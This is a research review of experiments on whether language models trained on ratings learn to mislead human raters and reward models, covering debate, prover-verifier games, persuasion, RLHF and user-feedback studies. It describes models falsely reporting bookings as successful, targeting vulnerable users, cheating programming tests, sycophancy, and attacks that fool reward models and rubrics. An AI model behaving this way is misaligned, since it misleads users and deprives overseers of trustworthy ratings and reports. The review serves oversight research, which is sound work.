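In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did optimise their models, but against an AI judge rather than people. They then asked people two-choice questions about science-fiction stories they could not read, with advice from language models that had read them. In one condition, a single adviser argued for an answer, which was wrong about half the time. In the other, two advisers debated. The advisers could support their arguments with quotations, and a program marked those that appeared in the story.

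To make an adviser more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had it write 16 versions of each argument. A second language model, GPT-4-Turbo, estimated which version would best convince a judge, and the adviser used that one. This is a modest form of optimisation because it selects from what the adviser already writes and doesn't change the adviser itself.

The 21 human judges were selected for how well they agreed with one another and explained their answers. In the final test, they made 953 judgements on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after hearing a single adviser. People with no adviser were right 60% of the time on a separate set of questions.

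The 78% accuracy figure covers honest and dishonest advisers in equal parts. If the judges made no mistakes with honest advisers, they were wrong 44% of the time with dishonest ones. That is the highest possible rate, and it is only slightly worse than the 40% error rate of people without advice. The dishonest advisers did mislead people, but in this setting a persuasive liar may have left them little worse off than having no adviser, perhaps because even a liar had to quote the story accurately.

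Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 mistaken judgements. In 74% of the mistakes made with a single adviser, the judge failed to draw out the decisive evidence. The adviser quoted passages that fitted the wrong answer and avoided those that contradicted it. The judge accepted an answer without plausible evidence in only 14% of these mistakes. Most judges were therefore trying to check the answer, but they could not tell whether the adviser was hiding evidence. In debates, mistakes most often occurred because the honest side chose its quotations poorly.

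Combining several people's answers, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy by up to ten percentage points. The adviser's honesty was randomized separately for each person, so the combined answers to a question could include some from people who had been told the truth. The gain therefore does not necessarily mean that the errors were mostly individual. Raters who all read the same misleading output would not have that protection.

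The evidence that more optimisation produces more deception comes mainly from AI judges. When advisers chose from more versions of each argument, dishonest advisers benefited more than honest ones and the AI judge's accuracy fell. With human judges, Khan and colleagues found that two weaker advisers were less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo. But the advisers were different models and answered different questions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of optimisation.

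Later work found that the AI judge believed a single adviser about 90% of the time, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI. A follow-up experiment used a judge with better-calibrated confidence and trained its debaters to win. Debate was the only method in which the judge's accuracy clearly improved as the debaters became stronger. This result supports debate as a fix, but an easily exploited AI judge also makes a single adviser look more dangerous than it might be to people.

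### Training a model to write convincing wrong solutions

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) trained an adversary in the full sense used here. A large language model, the prover, wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems with known answers, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be correct. Training rewarded the prover for solutions that were convincing and correct when it was instructed to be helpful, and for ones that were convincing and wrong when it was instructed to be "sneaky".

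For the sneaky role, let V be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for other solutions to the same problem. The reward was

- V if the solution was wrong and V was above zero;
- −V if the solution was correct and V was above zero;
- −1 if V was zero or below.

The prover therefore gained most from wrong solutions that scored well, and it was penalized for obvious mistakes. After each round, Kirchner and colleagues trained a new verifier on a mixture including the latest solutions from both roles, then reset the prover to its original state and trained it against the new verifier. The audit uses the same cycle of attack and repair, but with human raters instead of a small model.

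The repairs made the verifier harder to fool. In later rounds, separate adversaries took longer to find a successful attack. When the verifier's initial training used about 1% as much computing power as the prover's, no adversary after the first round succeeded within 8,000 steps. A verifier with 0.1% as much remained vulnerable until the fourth round. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because the prover could imitate its mistakes more easily. These results partly address the worry that repeated repairs may never produce a robust overseer, but only for the kinds of attack the researchers tried.

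One failed version gave the sneaky prover the same large penalty for every correct solution, however convincing. The two roles soon began to write in recognisably different styles, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier learned to detect the style instead of the errors. Raters who study examples from an adversarial policy might also learn to recognise its style instead of the errors, and then miss a similar error in an ordinary model's writing.

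Over the rounds, the sneaky solutions changed from obvious blunders to mostly sound reasoning with one small flaw, such as mistranslating a sentence into an equation. People seem likely to miss that kind of error, given the earlier evidence that they tend to pass summaries whose sentences are mostly correct.

The human evidence is weak, however. In a pilot study, ten people had one minute to judge each solution. They identified most of the sneaky solutions in the early rounds, but their accuracy fell in later ones. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because its participants saw the rounds in order over a month. Tiredness or boredom could explain the decline. Practice would have raised their accuracy and hidden some of the adversary's progress.

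The main study was much larger, with 75 people, 45 seconds per solution and 15,983 judgements, but it did not include the sneaky solutions. Solutions from the helpful role became easier for people to judge as training went on. So a small verifier's preferences carry over to people to some extent, which makes it more plausible that a successful attack on the verifier would also work on people, though the study did not test this directly.

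### Learning from what persuaded people

The largest experiments used people's reactions as training data. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with statements about an issue on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

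The researchers tried two ways of training for persuasion. First, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. Second, they used a reward model in place of people, as in RLHF. They trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's opinion. At each turn, the language model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

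Imitation made no clear difference to persuasion. The reward model increased the persuasive effect of two models whose weights anyone can download by an average of 2.3 points. The effect of the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the level of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues report that training increased persuasion by as much as 51%. For leading commercial models, the reward model added only about 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their replies were more alike and gave it less to choose from.

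Accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. With the reward model, the open models' share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. Instructions to argue with facts and evidence were the most persuasive of eight prompting strategies, but they reduced the accuracy of claims by a newer version of GPT-4o from 78% to 62%. Under the most persuasive combination of conditions, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, compared with about six claims and 16% on average. That is six to seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

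The models seem to have persuaded people with the quantity of information they gave. More of it was wrong when they gave more, but the falsehoods themselves may not have been persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion after the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. An adversary that overwhelms raters in this way would be hard to stop by warning them about lies, since most of its claims would be true.

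A change in attitude is not a rating error, though. Most of the political questions had no correct answer, so someone who changed their mind might have moved closer to the truth, further from it, or neither. The participants were also not trying to check the models' claims. Raters asked to find false statements might catch some that these participants ignored, but raters who score an answer's overall quality might respond to quantity much as the participants did. To turn this into an audit, researchers would have to reward the model when people approved claims that a fact-checker had rejected, and measure how often they did.

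### How much of an audit anyone has run

The experiments cover different parts of a full audit:

| Study | How the adversary improved | Test on people | Ground truth | Repair and new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues | Training against a simulation of 484 people's choices | 157 new people in the main task | Only in the key-pressing task | No |
| Li and Yin | Optimisation against a simulation of 272 people's decisions | 310 new people | Yes | No |
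| Barnes and Christiano | Human debaters' own ingenuity | Yes, without reported win rates | Yes | Yes, repeatedly |
| *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* | No optimisation against the quiz takers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Khan and colleagues | Selection by an AI model | 21 selected judges | Yes | Debate as a remedy, but no new attack |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Training against a small AI verifier | A flawed pilot with ten people | Yes | Yes, for the verifier only |
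| Hackenburg and colleagues | Selection by a reward model trained on people's reactions | Thousands of people | For claims, but not for opinions | No |

None of these studies carried out the whole process on working raters. Most participants were volunteers from recruitment sites. Khan et al. and Kirchner et al. used paid annotators, but on tasks the researchers designed for the experiment, not on a developer's ordinary rating work.

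The studies leave little doubt that an adversary can change people's answers. There is much less evidence that training makes a model's text better at getting errors past people, which an audit of an RLHF pipeline assumes. The most direct test is Kirchner and colleagues' pilot. Its problems are easy to fix, since a new version could use as many people as their main study, mix solutions from different rounds in a random order, and include wrong solutions from an ordinary model for comparison.

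## Does ordinary training find the same errors on its own?

An audit rewards its adversary for misleading raters. An ordinary policy can also earn approval by doing the task well, so it may never need to exploit raters' mistakes. If ordinary policies exploit them anyway, audits are urgent, because any developer who trains on ratings is already reinforcing that behavior. If they rarely do, audits are mostly useful as preparation for harder tasks and more capable models.

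### What a rater cannot see

One early case involved no adversary. *AI Finds A Way* recounts a 2017 experiment in which people trained a robot claw to grasp objects by comparing pairs of short video clips. The camera showed the scene from a single angle, and the claw learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

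Training can favor this trick because people reward what looks like a grasp. Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. People who see an apparent grasp are 90% sure it is real, so they value it at 0.9. If people can see its failures, a policy that tries to grasp the object and succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 on average. A policy that always blocks the view scores 0.9 without grasping the object, the same as a policy that grasps it every time.

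The same reasoning applies whenever raters see only part of what a model does. Let G(s) be the true value of a sequence of events s, and let O(s) be the part the rater sees. The rater has to infer the rest, so their estimate averages over everything that might have happened:

G-obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′),

where B is the probability the rater gives to each possibility s′. Ordinary training raises the average of G-obs, while developers want to raise the average of G.

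Unless one policy is best on both measures, the policy with the highest average G-obs has a higher G-obs and a lower G than the policy with the highest average G, so the gap between the rater's estimate and the truth is larger. That gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so it can grow only if raters overestimate the policy more, underestimate it less, or both.

In the claw example, the average overestimate rises from 0 to 0.9. Reducing an underestimate can also do harm. For example, a child who vacuums only the rooms their parents are in gets more credit for the work but leaves the rest of the house dirty.

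This argument compares the best possible policies and assumes that raters' beliefs stay fixed. It doesn't show how close real training comes to those policies, or whether raters would grow suspicious after seeing hundreds of identical grasps. Developers who knew exactly what raters believed could sometimes infer the true values from the ratings, but some ambiguity would usually remain because two events that look the same get the same rating.

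### An experiment with ordinary rewards

Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in language models, using human judges. They used the programming task described earlier and a reading task, in which a policy had to choose between two answers to a question about a story and argue for its choice. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and groups of three to five people with no time limit had decided the correct answers.

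Both policies were small, with 7 billion parameters each. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about similar stories, and a general one trained on users' choices on Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they based the reward on whether the code passed the two simplest tests.

Thirty-five freelancers judged the reading task. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. They could consult the story and had three minutes per question. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write their own tests and run the code. For each task, the evaluators judged the model's outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions. They didn't know which version had written an output, and nobody saw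 the same question twice.

A correct verdict on a reading question paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50. The pay for programming also depended on stated confidence:

| Programming verdict | Fully confident | 75% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | $9 | $4 |
| Wrong | $1 | $2 |

Answering "unsure" paid $2, but a student with no idea whether a program worked could expect $5 from claiming certainty (an even chance of $9 or $1). Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage undecided answers, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability.

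RLHF raised approval in every condition but barely improved correctness:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate rose by 24.1 points on reading questions with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on programming. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

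Evaluators used their full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so laziness doesn't explain the decline. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading conditions and for 90% in programming, so the decline wasn't due to a few gullible people either, although with only ten students the programming result was barely statistically significant. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the model improved at the task and its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

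The evaluators' explanations suggest how the outputs fooled them. Before training, the reading policy's wrong arguments often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were consistent, and the policy's invented or selectively quoted evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote before training, but some passed all three to five tests afterwards. The programs were also harder to read after training, so students relied more on the tests.

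Wen and colleagues also tried to use the model's internal activity to detect its wrong outputs. Their method worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on their own model. A detector that works on a model trained to deceive may therefore miss errors that ordinary training produces. This matters for audits, which train a model to deceive in order to prepare for those errors.

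### The missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this experiment. When they repeated the reading task, the trained policy gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

The code pointed to two causes. First, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument without the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. Second, the code cut the policy's copy of the story to at most 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o review the shortened stories, and it judged that about 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from them. GPT-4o was a reasonable judge,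 since it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly from the full stories.

If 87% of questions are unanswerable and the policy has to guess on those, its expected accuracy is at most 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.5 = 56.5%. The original policy started at about 52% and finished at about 50%. Accuracy therefore had little room to rise, and the main thing left for the policy to learn was how to sound convincing.

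Chandna and colleagues then fixed the version with the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy and reward then rose together during training, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%.

In a further run, they kept the newer model and the reasoning step but removed the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but they no longer saw reward hacking, which they define as accuracy falling while the reward rises. The full story therefore accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. The newer model or the reasoning step was enough to stop the decline, but they did not test the two separately.

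The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The experiment's code truncated about 35% of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that students found hard to read. The critics would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

The researchers did not repeat the human study, retrain the programming policy, or repair the version that used the task-specific reward model, which had produced the 24.1-point rise. They expect that version to have the same problem, because its reward model wasn't given the story either. Each repaired run took about three days on eight high-end processors, and they had little computing time.

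Wen and colleagues replied that cutting text short is common in widely used training software, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long documents even if the leading ones have it. They said they withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. They stand by their description of the deception as unintended, but accept that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

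The reply is weaker on the reward model than on computing power. The original paper mentioned neither the missing story nor the shortened one. The human evaluators did have the story, so the reward model had less information than the people whose approval it was meant to predict. The reply also cites the debate experiments by Khan and colleagues. The judges in those experiments couldn't read the story either, but they had verified quotations to rely on.

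### What survives the critique

The human results still stand, since none of the faults affected how evaluators judged the outputs, and nobody has rerun that part of the study. Evaluators who had the story, and who earned more for correct verdicts, approved far more wrong answers after the policy was trained. The policy had learned to write arguments that scored well with a reward model that never saw the story, and these arguments also persuaded people who had it.

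This is some of the best evidence that training can make a model's text better at getting errors past people, which the experiments with deliberate adversaries left in doubt. The faults made the reading task close to an accidental audit, because the policy could seldom work out the right answer and so training mostly selected for convincing arguments, as an adversarial incentive would. The experiment is therefore better evidence that audits are feasible than that ordinary training makes them redundant.

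The reading task now gives little support to the second claim, that standard RLHF misleads people by default, because developers usually try to give a policy the information it needs to be right. The programming result is harder to dismiss, because most prompts were complete and the reward imitated how the students tested programs. But it comes from one small model and ten students, and a developer with more ratings might build a better reward.

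In the repaired run, accuracy rose because correct answers had become a reliable way to earn reward, not because anyone had made the judges harder to fool. About 28% of the final answers were still wrong. Nobody showed those answers to people, so it is unclear whether they were easier or harder to catch than the original model's errors.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) is consistent with the human results but provides less direct evidence. It compared a model before and after RLHF on a set of marketplace conversations. After RLHF, more than 80% of the model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. The answers also contained more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with literally true statements. Approval and misleading language rose together, but the study doesn't show that evaluators approved answers they would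 have rejected if they had known the facts.

### When users give the feedback

Companies also train models on their users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings are free and arrive continuously. They also come from people with a personal stake in the answer, who may like a reply that harms them later.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with simulated users. Language models played people who wanted therapy, help with a booking, advice on a risky decision, or a conversation about politics, and then rated the assistant. The assistant was Llama 3 8B, which its developer had already trained to behave safely. Each round of training made well-rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

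Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In the booking task, the tool always failed, but users couldn't see this and tended to mark the assistant down for reporting an error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. Like the claw example, this is a case of partial observation. In the therapy task, the assistant learned to encourage drug use and other harmful behavior in users who wanted approval for it.

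Since most real users would not reward such replies, Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users vulnerable to them. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to recognise them from details of their background and to behave harmfully only with them.

This is because training optimizes the average rating. Suppose that endorsing a harmful plan gains 1 point from each of the vulnerable 2% of users and loses 0.5 points from everyone else. Doing it to everyone changes the average rating by 0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 0.5 = −0.47, so training discourages it. Doing it only to the vulnerable users raises the average by 0.02. The gain is small, but no ratings fall to offset it.

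Paid raters give a policy less opportunity to target gullible people. The policy usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can't treat gullible raters differently and gains only from tactics that work on average. Raters who hold the conversation themselves are an exception, because their messages give the policy clues about them. An audit in which raters judge other people's conversations would therefore miss targeted manipulation. To find it, auditors would have to give the adversary as much information about each rater as the deployed model has about its users.

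Williams and colleagues tested two remedies, with mixed results. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity but did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy task. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some tasks, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making them, which is harder to detect.

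The simulation is weaker evidence of how often real people would reward such behavior. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble, and wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward it. They defended the realism of their results partly by citing the experiment by Wen and colleagues, reasoning that paid raters should be harder to exploit than users, so an effect on paid raters would understate the danger. A later critique, which Carroll co-wrote, weakens that defence.

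In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained models to attract "Love" reactions from real users and tested three versions in a live product, with at least a million prompts for each. Versions whose training gave more weight to predicted reactions received more "Love" reactions. The most strongly optimised version also began to end conversations unnecessarily. The researchers noticed this fault by reading the replies, whereas the failure in the booking task was hidden.

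### The GPT-4o update

The best-known real case is the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI had trained it with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

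OpenAI's longer account explains why its checks had failed. Results on prepared questions looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk before but hadn't explicitly asked its expert testers to look for it. In a trial with a small group of users, it measured their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers, and how much they used the model. The new reward had trained the model to win much the same reactions, so good scores could not show whether the model had become better or only more pleasing.

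This is strong evidence that ordinary training at a leading company can exploit people's reactions, and that the company may find out only after release. It is weaker evidence about paid raters, since the new ratings came from users. It also wasn't a controlled experiment, because the update changed how the model used memory and recent data too. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. A user who enjoys flattery has not necessarily made a mistake, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage flattery.

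The company has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would block releases over behavior problems even when the measurements look good. These tests should catch the same fault if it returns, but they may not catch a new one.

### When a model's own outputs bias the ratings

Most studies of sycophancy record where it appears without identifying its cause. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that a full explanation would have to trace the bias from people's comparisons to the learned reward and then to the policy. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, traced a bias they had planted through these steps and found that training can amplify an unwanted habit even when raters judge correctly.

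The problem arises because developers usually collect ratings on the model's own answers, and a rating records which answer is better but not why. Suppose a model's good answers happen to promote a certain brand and its poor answers do not. Raters choose the good answers, so answers with the brand keep winning, and the reward model may learn to reward the brand as well as the quality.

To test this, Hahm and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give two kinds of answer to prompts containing a common phrase. About half the answers were meant to be helpful and use the word "AI" often, and the rest to be unhelpful and not use the word. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-ranked answers to each prompt became a training pair.

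In 41% of the pairs only the winning answer contained the word "AI", and in 0.12% only the losing answer did. But when two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time. The reward model trained on its rankings scored the one with "AI" higher 77% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers containing the word rose from 19% to nearly 100%.

People showed the same bias as GPT-4.1. Hahm and colleagues asked 20 participants to each pick the best and worst of four answers to 50 prompts. They excluded seven cases in which a participant picked the same answer as both best and worst, which left 993. In 36.05% of these, the best answer contained the word and the worst did not, while the reverse was true in 1.31%. The survey confirms that the bias would enter human ratings, although the models in the experiment were trained on GPT-4.1's rankings.

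The effect also appeared with more harmful habits, including political propaganda, brand promotion and statements in favour of the model's own survival. It depended on the link between the habit and quality. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised the share with the habit from 11% to 33% when answers with the habit were only slightly better than the others, but did not raise it when they were no better.

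Fresh ratings, which other researchers propose as a general fix, worked slowly here. The habit kept spreading quickly for three rounds, and the ratings substantially suppressed it only in the fifth, when answer quality also improved more slowly.

A standard audit would probably miss this problem, because these raters approved the better answer. Auditors would have to compare answers of equal quality with and without the suspected habit, as Hahm and colleagues did with their reward model. They would also need to know which habit to look for. Hahm and colleagues say it is still unknown whether any model develops such a link without deliberate training.

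### The errors that training leaves behind

Training can make a model's remaining mistakes harder to catch even if the model never learns to deceive. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI argue this in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which is about using AI agents to research the safety of future AI systems. Reviewers penalise only the errors they notice, so training removes those and leaves the ones they overlook.

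To see how large the effect could be, suppose a model gives 50 wrong answers in every 100. Raters approve 20% of the 40 answers with obvious errors and 80% of the 10 with subtle errors. Training then removes 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 40 | 4 |
| Subtle errors | 10 | 9 |
| Wrong answers approved | 16 | 8 |
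| False positive rate | 32% | 62% |

The model has improved a great deal and raters approve half as many wrong answers as before, yet the false positive rate has almost doubled. A rise in that rate therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned to mislead anyone, and an audit should also report the total number of bad outputs that raters approve. Wen and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing only questions that both versions of their model got wrong. Correctness also barely changed in their experiment, so the model fixing its obvious errors can't explain much of their result.

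For many products, eight approved errors are clearly better than sixteen. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with work where a single approved error could be disastrous, such as a report that wrongly concludes a powerful AI system is safe to deploy. In most fields, later experiments expose such mistakes, but here the mistake might be discovered only after the system had caused serious harm. They add that AI agents may make kinds of mistakes that people don't, which reviewers may not think to look for, and that agents may produce so much work that reviewers check it hastily.

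This argument is about future systems, and they did not test it on reviewers. They do cite developers' 2026 reports on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The reading policy that never saw enough of the story could not succeed honestly either. But many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, and the figures don't show whether human ratings taught the models to behave this way.

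One experiment they propose is close to an audit. One team would instruct an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, another team would look for them with AI assistance, and the researchers would record which kinds were missed. Instructing an agent takes fewer resources than training one, but it would probably uncover fewer of the reviewers' weaknesses, because the agent would not learn from which errors they had missed before.

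## Can simulated raters and AI judges stand in for people?

Training an adversary takes far more judgements than people can easily supply. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small language models in runs of 120 steps, with eight answers to each of 32 questions at every step, so one run needed up to 30,720 judgements. Human raters would need 1,536 hours to make that many at three minutes each, the time Wen and colleagues allowed for a reading question. The judgements would cost between $46,000 and $92,000 at $1.50 to $3 each.

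Auditors will therefore mostly train against a surrogate rater (a model of human judgement) and show people only the finished outputs. The surrogate might be a network fitted to people's choices, a reward model, or a language model asked to grade answers.

A surrogate may approve bad outputs that people would reject, so the search finds a flaw that the raters don't have. It may also reject bad outputs that people would approve, which hides a real weakness. Even a weakness that the surrogate shares with people can stay hidden. Suppose the surrogate approves 90% of wrong answers with feature A and 80% of those with feature B, while people approve 5% and 60%. If the policy learns in each round to write more of what the surrogate approved, the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, per round. If A and B start out equally common, A is about 111 times as common as B after 40 rounds.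 People then reject nearly everything the policy writes, and the auditors may never learn about B.

### A flaw that people would not share

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to find gibberish that a reward model scores highly. The language model wrote an answer, and a program turned it into gibberish by replacing each token with another according to a fixed rule. They then used the reward model's score for the gibberish to train the language model. The main reward model they attacked had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models.

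| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Gibberish before training | −18.2 | 1.1% |
| Gibberish after training | 43.8 | 100% |

A second replacement rule succeeded 97.6% of the time. Random nonsense scored badly, so finding the flaw required a search. The flaw was also narrow, since cutting the text from 2,048 tokens to 1,792 under the second rule lowered its average score from above 30 to about 7.

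Zhang and colleagues did not ask people to rate the gibberish, but raters would almost certainly prefer a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog to repeated fragments of code. An audit that used this reward model in place of raters would have produced a false alarm.

If the reward model is part of the pipeline under audit, the flaw is real. Ordinary training is less likely to reach it, though, because the researchers removed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model and scrambled the policy's text, a step no ordinary pipeline includes.

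### Automated audits of reward models

Automated audits usually aim to repair a reward model, not to learn about the raters behind it. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an adversary against one reward model and used a second as the reference overseer. If the target's score for an answer, R₁, is higher than its average score for the starting model's answers to the same prompt, the adversary earns

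R₁ − λR₂,

where R₂ is the second reward model's score. Otherwise it incurs a large penalty. In the experiments λ was between 8 and 12, so the adversary gained much more by making the second score worse than by raising the first.

They kept the answers on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly, paired each with an ordinary answer marked as the winner, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the target's training data without anyone having to label them. After two rounds of attack and retraining, the attack stopped working. RLHF with the repaired reward model could run for up to three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. The procedure also took three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF.

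The adversary found much worse failures than ordinary training did. In a test that used a larger reward model's scores as the true scores, Bukharin and colleagues looked for answers that the target scored above average but the larger model scored far below normal. The adversary produced such an answer for 93% of training prompts, while an ordinary policy trained for three times too long did so for 3%.

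They also attacked three leading reward models and asked four people, who did not know which method had produced each answer, to compare adversarial answers with ordinary ones. The table shows how often each judge confirmed that the reward model had picked the worse answer.

| Reward model attacked | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
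| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Most of the attacks did not fool people. Each reward model had a different weakness. One rewarded answers that repeated the prompt, another tolerated nonsense in the middle of a long text, and the third overrated answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model worked poorly or not at all on the others.

An auditor who relied on Llama 405B would have missed most of the failures that people confirmed in the 70B model. The scoring may explain some of these misses, because an AI judge's preference counted only if it stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

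The method is poorly suited to finding human errors, because an answer earns a high reward only when the second reward model scores it badly. If both reward models have learned from human ratings to favor a confident tone, the adversary gains little by sounding confident. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that they would miss flaws common to all their reward models, which would include any error the models had all learned from raters.

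Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a detector alongside the adversary in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. Their "Hacker" is a language model rewarded for getting high scores from a fixed reward model and for evading the "Auditor". The Auditor is a small network that takes the reward model's internal activity as input and estimates the probability A that an answer's score is legitimate. Both keep learning, and the Auditor also trains on old exploits so that it can still detect them.

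The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on the reward R × A^γ, where R is the reward model's score, A is the Auditor's probability that the answer is genuine, and γ sets how severe the correction is. On a test set, A averaged 0.82 for genuine answers and 0.19 for exploits. With γ = 2, an answer rated 0.82 keeps 67% of its score and one rated 0.19 keeps 4%.

| Measure | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | With the Auditor |
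|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 36.2% | 72.4% | 38.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 148 | 347 | 162 |
| Programs that game their tests | 4.2% | 61.3% | 19.6% |

Helpfulness and performance on hidden programming tests did not decline. Detection transferred well between sycophancy and excessive length, but poorly to and from programming. An Auditor trained on sycophancy ranked a genuine program above a gamed one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector built for one kind of exploit therefore may not catch another.

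The training labels also limit what the Auditor can learn about raters. Beigi and colleagues labeled the answers people had preferred as genuine and the Hacker's answers as exploits, so when raters had preferred a flattering or false answer, the Auditor learned to accept it. In the sycophancy experiment, the preferences came from the HH-RLHF dataset, whose raters measurably favored agreement.

### Attacking a grading rubric

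Developers increasingly use language models to grade open-ended work against a rubric, a weighted list of things an answer should include and errors it should avoid. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that attacks each rubric before any policy trains on it.

One model writes a task, such as a question from a doctor, and its rubric. An adversary reads the rubric and writes an answer that meets as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. The same underlying model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric, and an LLM judge scores both. The rubric passes only if the honest answer scores at least 0.20 higher. Nearly 99% of the rubrics failed.

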